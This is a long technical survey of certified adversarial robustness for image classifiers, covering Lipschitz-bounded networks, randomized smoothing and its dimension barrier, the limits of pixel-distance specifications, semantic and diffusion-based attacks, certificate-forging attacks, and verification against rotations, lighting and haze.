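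Convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image, are harder to make distance-preserving, and most image classifiers depend on them. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image or reverse its sign, but cannot blur it or detect an edge. A blur would not amplify changes, but it would shrink some differences between images that the classifier needs for a large margin. Their architecture, LipNeXt, therefore combines shifts with orthogonal matrices that mix the channels.

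This approach does not work for the attention layers in transformers. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the input gets larger. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A developer who wants a Lipschitz certificate therefore usually has to give up transformers, the architecture behind most large models.

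### Results for Lipschitz networks

Hu and colleagues published the following results in January 2026. All radii are in ℓ2, and 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 stand for 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
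| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These results were better than nearly all the earlier Lipschitz results in the comparison. One exception was a 2022 network that certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42 without extra data, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

The extra training images came from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Without them, larger networks learned to be robust mainly on their training images. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset, increasing the network's size from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

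On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter design had 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained for a radius of 0.14. When trained for a radius of 1, it had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, so a developer who wants the larger radius gives up 16 points of ordinary accuracy. The new network's certified accuracy at radius 1 is well above the best earlier Lipschitz result of 14.2%, but it still has certificates for the right answer on fewer than one image in four.

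Larger networks may help further, but the gains require many more parameters. In tests on 400 of ImageNet's classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times wider, which increased it from 64 million to a billion parameters and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a narrower network deeper stopped helping after 64 layers.

### Certificates from a vote

Randomized smoothing places no restrictions on the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel in copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network's answer on a single noisy or clean image.

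The radius formula comes from considering the most fragile network that could have produced the observed votes. Let p₁ be the winning label's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's. An attacker who moves the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The winning label loses the most votes if all its votes come from the side of the cloud opposite the direction of δ. In this worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the region with that label from everything else.

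Only the noise along the direction of δ matters here, and it follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. For the winning label to have a share of p₁, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p₁) from the original input, where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given number of standard deviations and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. After the attack the boundary is closer by ‖δ‖₂, so the winning share is at least:

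Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share is at most:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

The winner stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger. Solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the formula for the certified radius, as *Position* states it:

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64.

### Why more votes add little

Nobody can calculate the true vote shares of a large network, so a program has to estimate them from a sample. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p₁ is 1. If the true share is p, the chance that all n votes agree is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.001 gives the lowest share consistent with the result at 99.9% confidence. The runner-up's share is then at most 1 − p, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p).

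| Votes, all for the same label | Lower limit on the true share | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Going from 100,000 to a million votes takes ten times the computation and increases the maximum radius by 14%. Disagreement among the votes affects the radius much more. If 1,000 of the 100,000 votes go to other labels, the radius falls from 3.81σ to about 2.29σ.

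The other way to get a larger radius is to add more noise. But the network then classifies noisier images, so it makes more mistakes and its votes are more divided. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 1 with 100,000 votes, σ must be at least 0.26 even if every vote is for the same class, or about 0.44 if 1% are for other classes. Pixel values only range from 0 to 1, so noise at these levels is plainly visible and hides fine detail.

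The number of votes also makes evaluation slow. On a machine that classifies 1,000 images a second, certifying one image with 100,000 votes takes 100 seconds. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take about 58 days. Mangal and colleagues note that papers on smoothing, including *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, typically use only 1% of this set, or 500 images, because of the time required.

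Such a small sample makes the results less precise. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points for 500 images, compared with 1.2 points for 10,000. Small differences between published smoothing methods on ImageNet may therefore be due to chance, although testing two methods on the same images makes the comparison more reliable.

Several machines can share the votes, since each noisy copy is independent of the others, but the total cost stays the same.

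### Removing the noise before classifying

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so early smoothing methods trained a network specially for each noise level. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of the classifier to clean up each noisy copy of the image. The certificate is valid however well the denoiser works, because the proof allows any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined. A poor denoiser makes the votes more divided, which shrinks the certified radius.

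Adding a denoiser lets developers certify existing image classifiers without retraining them. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models are very effective denoisers, and ready-made components have been enough to achieve leading results. However, this adds computation because the denoiser has to run for every vote, up to 100,000 times per image.

Recent work has tried to make the votes more accurate using the same components. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that diffusion models misestimate the noise they should remove, so the cleaned images differ from the classifier's training images and accuracy falls. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors gave the best ℓ2 results until then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also gives up some of the convenience of denoised smoothing, because the classifier must be retrained.

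In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted the denoising to each input. Adaptation complicates the proof, because an attacker's change can influence every later step. They treated the process as a long series of noisy steps and bounded the attacker's total influence using methods from differential privacy, which limits how much one change in the data can affect a random output. Their method improved both ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

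### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞ certificates

Smoothing is much less useful against small changes to every pixel. An ℓ∞ change of ε to an image with d numbers has an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r covers an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, which makes √d about 388. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the largest ℓ∞ radius is 3.81σ/388, or about 0.0098σ.

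Certifying a change of eight brightness levels on such an image would require σ of at least 3.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would obscure the picture. The same guarantee on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images would require σ of at least 0.46.

A better formula for the same votes would not remove this barrier. If a classifier looks only at an image's average brightness, random noise mostly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of σ/√d. But an attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the average by the full ε. With σ = 1 and d = 150,528 numbers per image, the standard deviation is 0.0026, so an attack of 0.01, or two and a half brightness levels, is enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

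A certificate based only on vote shares must hold even if the network behaves like this. Other noise distributions have the same problem if each pixel's noise is independent and has standard deviation σ, because the average of many such values is still approximately normal, with standard deviation σ/√d. The barrier limits what can be proved from votes and does not show that the network itself is fragile. Interval bounds and SortNet avoid it because they use the network's weights and work directly with ℓ∞ distance.

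### Comparing the three approaches

Published accuracies for the three approaches are hard to compare because they refer to different norms. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 108/255 also covers every ℓ∞ change up to about 1.95/255, which is close to the 2/255 in the certified-training results. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues has 55.8% certified accuracy at the ℓ2 radius of 108/255, compared with 66.04% for the standard-width MTL-IBP network at the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The Hu network has higher ordinary accuracy, 92.7% compared with 83.54%, but it also had extra training images.

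Certified training therefore gives more protection against small changes spread over the whole image, but the ℓ2 certificate covers many changes that the ℓ∞ certificate does not. For example, a change of 0.1 to a single pixel value is within an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 but far exceeds an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| | Certified training | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to certify one image | From one interval calculation to 1,000 seconds or more of search | One pass through the network | Typically 100,000 passes |
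| Type of guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Holds with a stated probability |
| Choice of network | Needs special training; the results above mostly come from seven-layer networks | Needs special layers and training; up to two billion parameters | Almost any network, including existing ones |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Typical radius | 1/255 to 8/255 | 0.14 to 0.42, recently 1 | Often 1 on ImageNet; at most 3.8σ with 100,000 votes |

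*Position* notes that Lipschitz methods often give smaller certified radii than smoothing. The usual test radii reflect this difference. Hu and colleagues describe 0.14 as the common choice for Lipschitz networks and 1 for smoothing. Smoothing suits an existing large model when a user can wait for the answer, but it is a poor choice for a camera that produces many images a second unless the operator can afford a lot of hardware.

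A Lipschitz network is fast enough to check each camera image as it arrives, but run-time checks need about twice the certified radius, for the reason given in the first section. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' largest network correctly labels and certifies 81.7% of images at a radius of 0.14. If the system must also keep answering after any attack of that size, the guarantee covers only the 68.6% certified at a radius of 0.28.

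## Why pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning

Most certificates treat two images as similar if their pixel values are close. The guarantee therefore does not cover images that look alike but have very different pixel values. It also forces the classifier to mislabel at least one of two images when they show different things but have close pixel values.

### Images that look alike but are far apart

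If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches to the opposite colour. The picture looks the same, but every value has changed by 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no two images can be further apart in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. A plain mid-grey rectangle is only half as far from the original, even though it has no stripes.

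Image compression engineers ran into the same problem long before certificates existed. They often measured damage to an image by its mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to its values. This equals the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values, so it ranks changes to an image exactly as ℓ2 does. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, say that it performs poorly as a visual measure. They demonstrate this with altered versions of a photograph of Albert Einstein that all have almost the same mean squared error. The brightened and contrast-stretched versions look fine, while those that were blurred, compressed or speckled with black and white are plainly damaged.

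Raising every pixel value by 0.07 gives a mean squared error of 0.07², or 0.0049. Changing 1% of the values by 0.7 gives the same error, since 0.01 × 0.7² is also 0.0049. Most people would barely notice the first change, but the second scatters bright specks over the picture.

### What a certificate in one norm guarantees in another

As the previous section showed, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d on an image with d values. For r = 0.5, this is about 2.3/255 on a CIFAR image (3,072 values) and 0.33/255 on an ImageNet image (150,528 values). The ImageNet certificate does not cover changing every value by one brightness level. It also does not cover a single pixel turning from black to white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and so has an ℓ2 size of √3, about 1.73.

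Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 is just as unfavourable. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031, because an attacker limited by ℓ2 could put the entire change into one value.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what an image shows. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's label and leaves the true label alone. An invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse. Writing F for the classifier and F* for the true label, it is an input x′ within ε of x with:

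F(x′) = F(x), but F*(x′) ≠ F*(x)

If x′ is within distance ε of x but has a different correct label, a classifier that is right about x and has a certificate there with radius ε must be wrong about x′, because the certificate guarantees that it gives both inputs the same label.

To find such inputs, Tramèr and colleagues started with a handwritten digit from MNIST and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that match. One version of the attack limited the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm). It grouped the differing pixels into clusters and changed only some of the clusters, so that an 8 could become a 3 by losing part of its outline. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A simpler version limited the change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) to 0.3 or 0.4.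 One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| Limit on the change | Who made it | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | Algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Person | 26% |
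| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Person | 88% |

If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, an attacker can fade white strokes from 1 to 0.6 and brighten new strokes from 0 to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between the old digit and the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues gave these images to a network with a proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test set stays at or above 87% under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but many of the labels it protects are wrong. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

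The theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack assumes that the true label never changes within the radius. That assumption fails for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, so the theorem does not apply. Tramèr and colleagues found readable digits outside the dataset that lay within 0.3 of a test image but belonged to another class. This problem is hard to see from the dataset alone, where Yang and colleagues found that training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart in ℓ∞.

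More robust networks did worse on these images. Among the altered digits that people had relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that they matched people's labels less often as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Each kind of attack was tested on only 50 or 100 digits, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

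### Why no single radius works

Suppose the nearest image with a different meaning is at distance ε* from an input, while some images with the same meaning as the input lie further away. A classifier that is robust only up to ε* can still fail on those more distant images. A larger robust radius can prevent some of these failures, but the classifier must then mislabel the nearby image with the different meaning.

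A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example per class, a classifier could then label every image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Learned similarity measures can therefore only approximate this ideal.

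Overly robust classifiers can still score well on a test set because the test images are unusually tidy. MNIST digits are centred and upright, with nearly black backgrounds and nearly white strokes. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 and hardly changes under an ℓ∞ change of 0.4, but a person would not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported no known method that reduced these errors while keeping robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

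### Meaning-changing perturbations in photographs

The problem seen on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 also occurs at the much smaller radii used for colour photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found it on CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255. They attacked their most robust network, which kept 73.71% accuracy under attack, and saved the 2,629 altered test images that fooled it. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a multimodal language model, then tried to label these images.

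Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their original label. Most of these were too ambiguous to recognise. In the other 39%, or roughly 280 images, most of the people gave the same wrong label that the network output. A classifier certified for the right label at 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 test image would have to label those images differently from most of the people.

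The study had only three raters, all from the team that ran it, so the sample is small and unrepresentative. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. But the raters were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, so the attacks clearly caused many of their errors. The choice of network also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

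Larger photographs can change by a larger distance before their meaning changes, unless the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of size 19 would miss the pineapple, while one that responds to some changes of that size might also respond to the noise. Current ImageNet certificates rarely exceed a radius of about 1 to 4, so for most photographs a more pressing problem is the number of harmless changes they don't cover.

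### Colour shifts and rotations

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) fooled classifiers by changing the colours of images. They described each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its brightness. Their attack adds one random number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves brightness unchanged. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, starting with small saturation shifts, until the classifier makes a mistake. The object keeps its shape, but a shift from pure red to pure green changes a pixel's red and green values by 1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

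| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG-16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images. Training on colour shifts helped a great deal, but training against ℓ∞ attacks made little difference. Hosseini and Poovendran relied only on their own judgement that the objects remained recognisable. Colour can also be part of an image's meaning, as it is for a traffic light, so a classifier should not ignore every colour shift.

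An even simpler attack is to rotate or shift the image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and kept any that fooled the classifier. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The attacker needs only the classifier's answers. Even one random rotation and shift lowered accuracy by up to 30%, so this weakness can cause errors when nobody is attacking.

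Attacks that follow the gradient work well for small pixel changes but were unreliable here. The classifier's loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient attack tends to stop at a low one. An attacker has only three numbers to choose, though, and can try a grid of values instead.

Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to rotations were largely independent, and that combining the two attacks reduced accuracy more than either alone. Their best defence trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, then took a majority vote over several rotated copies of each new image. Its ImageNet accuracy under the grid attack was 56%, compared with 34% for a network trained on random rotations and shifts. These accuracies are measured, but rotations and shifts have few parameters, which also makes proofs about rotations possible.

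### Photographs that nobody has altered

Some photographs fool classifiers without being altered. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs that users had uploaded and tagged. They discarded those it labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence, and removed by hand any that showed several objects. This left 7,500 photographs from 200 classes.

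ResNet-50 does badly on these images because they were selected for its mistakes. But DenseNet-121, a different network, was right on only about 2% of them, about 90 points below its usual accuracy, so the two networks share many weaknesses. Both networks are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Such photographs matter for certificates regardless of the exact score, because an attacker can submit one unmodified, as in the test set attack described earlier.

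### Attacks made with image generators

Recent attacks use diffusion models, the image generators described in the previous section, to make larger changes look natural. At each step of removing noise, *ScoreAdv* (2025) steers the generator towards an image that the classifier will mislabel. Two later papers adapt diffusion attacks for attackers with less access to the target classifier. *IDATA* (2026) aims to produce images that also fool other networks, and *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) targets classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

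Papers on such attacks often describe the results as imperceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with 346 people. They ran six attacks on a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, starting from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. Participants rated real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

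| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Average rating of altered images | Average rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colouring network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours objects from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
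| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

People noticed all six kinds of change. Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat gaps of up to 0.2 points as no real difference, and the smallest gap they found was 1.1 points. AdvPP's images were the hardest to spot but rarely fooled the network, while Natural Color Fool's images nearly always fooled it but were the easiest to spot.

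These results weaken the claim that large changes can go unseen, but they do not show that ℓp distance is a good measure of meaning. An image of a strangely coloured lizard still shows a lizard, and many attackers do not need to hide their changes. However, the participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. ACA often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original, so some of its successes may not have preserved the meaning.

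Attacks of this kind also work on networks they were not designed for. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tested 12 defended systems on images from an older colour attack on one network. The average error rate was 31%, compared with 7% on unaltered images. Several of those defences were designed to resist small pixel changes.

### Strong certificates for wrong labels

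The attacks so far aim only to change the label. *Breaking certified defenses* describes one, the Shadow Attack, that also aims to obtain a large certified radius for the wrong answer. For each wrong label, it searches for a change δ to the image x that minimises:

L(x + δ, wrong label) + a × colour(δ) + b × roughness(δ) + c × mismatch(δ)

Here L is a loss that falls as the certificate for the wrong label gets stronger. The colour term penalises changes to the image's average colours, the roughness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in δ, and the mismatch term penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each penalty. The resulting perturbation smoothly lightens and darkens the image, like a soft shadow. It can have a large ℓ2 norm and still look natural, because the penalties favour smoothness over a small total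 size.

Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image, so that most of the votes go to the wrong label. The version that could change the three colours separately succeeded on every image for which the classifier had given an answer. A stricter version, which changed all three colours equally, succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a "hook".

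| Dataset | Noise level σ | Average certified ℓ2 radius, unaltered images | Average certified ℓ2 radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper states that the forged certificates were larger on average, but its table supports this in only five of the seven settings. They were clearly smaller on ImageNet with more noise. To save computation, the researchers tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet photograph, which may have reduced the radii.

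As explained earlier, the certified radii before and after a successful attack add up to at most the size of the attack. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average radii add up to 1.12, so a typical attack must have moved the image at least about that far. An ℓ2 change of 1.12, spread evenly, shifts each of the image's 3,072 values by only about five brightness levels. A smooth change can therefore move an image outside its certified ball without dramatically altering how it looks.

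Users could not filter out these images by requiring a larger radius. In the same setting, a forged certificate one standard deviation below the forged average still had a radius of 0.51, which is larger than the genuine average. Adversarial training did not solve the problem either, since smoothed classifiers trained this way had an average radius of 0.60 on unaltered images and 0.65 on attacked ones.

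The researchers also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. For networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a valid certificate, while only about 28% of unaltered images received the right label with one. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that 46% to 50% of attacks produced a wrong label with a valid certificate, although its text gives a figure of roughly 15%. The paper supports its claim that the changes look natural with example images, but not with a study of human raters. Given the results of Fazlija and colleagues, this claim needs testing.

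### Robustness to one kind of change at the expense of another

One response is to defend against several kinds of change at once. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed that this can be impossible. They used an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. They compared ℓ∞ attacks with ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes.

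With the numbers from the second section, the 10,000 weak features add up to about 300 for label +1. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 can reverse the sign of this sum but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can lower the sum only to about 298. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails under the ℓ1 attack, while one that adds up the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label.

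Robustness to ℓ∞ changes can provably conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, rotating or shifting it can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier must rely either on the strong feature, which it can then lose track of, or on the weak features, which ℓ∞ changes can reverse.

The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under them. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and a rotation with a shift. Training on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image raised this accuracy to 65.7%. That is about five points below the best accuracy estimated from the separately trained networks, so the network kept most of the robustness to each kind of change.

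An attacker can still get past this defence by combining changes. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same step lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. Defending against each change on a list does not guarantee robustness to mixtures of them, and training time grows with every change added.

### When ℓp training helps with other changes

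Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to another. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against ℓ2 attacks may be a better choice than the more common ℓ∞ training. It also found that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to others and can even reduce robustness to them. The outcome depended on the size of the changes, so testing at a single radius can mislead.

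The benefit is less clear for changes outside the ℓp family. Adversarial training raised accuracy under colour shifts by less than three points in Hosseini and Poovendran's test. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), adversarial training lowered accuracy on natural changes such as elastic distortion, which bends an image as if it were printed on rubber. Training on elastic distortions improved robustness to adversarial changes and to nearly all the other natural changes in the study.

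ℓp training may also force attackers to make more obvious changes. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colour attacks looked cruder in their study than in the papers that introduced them. They suggest that the robust network may have required stronger changes, though the original papers may also have shown their best examples. All six attacks targeted the robust network, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

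## Certifying rotation, lighting and other realistic changes

A pixel ball leaves out rotations, colour shifts and most other changes that alter a picture's numbers without altering its meaning. Some researchers therefore keep the proofs but improve the specification, the formal statement of which inputs must receive which labels. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out that small ℓp changes to an image often correspond to nothing meaningful in the real world. Blur, haze and poor lighting are real-world changes that also cause errors. A more useful certificate would show that a label stays the same under a stated amount of haze.

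### From pixels to parameters

Many realistic changes depend on only one or two numbers, such as an angle or a brightness shift. Write g(x, κ) for the image that results from applying a change with setting κ to an image x. The verifier then has to prove:

for all κ in K, F(g(x, κ)) = F(x)

Here K is a range of settings, such as all angles from −10 to 10 degrees.

The linear classifier from the first section shows what this gains. It outputs "yes" when 3a − 2b + 0.5 is positive. At (0.5, 0.4) the score is 1.2, and the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.24. A brightness shift of t adds t to both coordinates, so the score becomes:

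3(0.5 + t) − 2(0.4 + t) + 0.5 = 1.2 + t

Darkening the input by 0.24 lowers the score only to 0.96. The pixel ball also includes changes that lower a and raise b at the same time, which no brightness shift can do. Large shifts clip both coordinates to 0 or 1, and the lowest score any shift can produce is 0.5. The label is therefore "yes" at every brightness, but the pixel certificate covers only shifts below 0.24.

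The choice of specification can also change which of two networks looks more robust. Paterson and colleagues model haze by mixing every pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The haze level ε runs from 0, a clear image, to 1, a solid colour. In a test of two small networks that read speed-limit signs, an ℓ∞ change of 0.002 to one sign was enough to fool the first network and 0.006 to fool the second, so the second looks more robust. But the first network withstood more haze, failing at ε = 0.623, compared with 0.525 for the second.

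### A layer placed before the network

Existing verifiers expect a network and an ℓp ball. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, found a way to give them both. Their tool, Semantify-NN, writes the change as an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness, the layer computes:

min(max(x + t, 0), 1) = relu(x + t) − relu(x + t − 1)

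A pixel of 0.9 with a shift of t = 0.3 becomes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, as it should. The image x is fixed, so t is the enlarged network's only input, and the verifier can treat a range of t as a one-dimensional ball. Similar layers handle contrast, hue, saturation and lightness.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared this with a simple conversion to pixel distance, which finds the lowest and highest values each pixel can reach and passes those limits to an ordinary verifier. The table shows average results for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. Splitting means dividing the range of settings into smaller intervals and proving robustness for each one.

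| Change | Certified after conversion to pixel distance | Certified with the added layer | Certified with the layer and splitting | Smallest change found to fool the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (on a scale of 0 to 6) | 0.00316 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.00167 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.00043 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The layer alone enlarged the certified ranges 60 to 110 times, and adding splitting raised the gain to 190 to 570 times. These figures come from 200 test images, each paired with one randomly chosen wrong label.

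For saturation and lightness, the certified range nearly reaches the point where a plain search finds a failure. For haze, Paterson and colleagues found that proof and testing gave the same threshold on all 30 images they checked. But Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a search can miss failures between the settings it tries. Testing a grid of a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees, for example, does not rule out a failure between 30 and 30.00009 degrees. Such narrow failures may be rare, and the evidence suggests that a dense search is a good substitute for a proof when there is only one parameter. With more parameters it quickly becomes a worse substitute, since testing every combination of a thousand settings for each of three parameters already takes a billion images.

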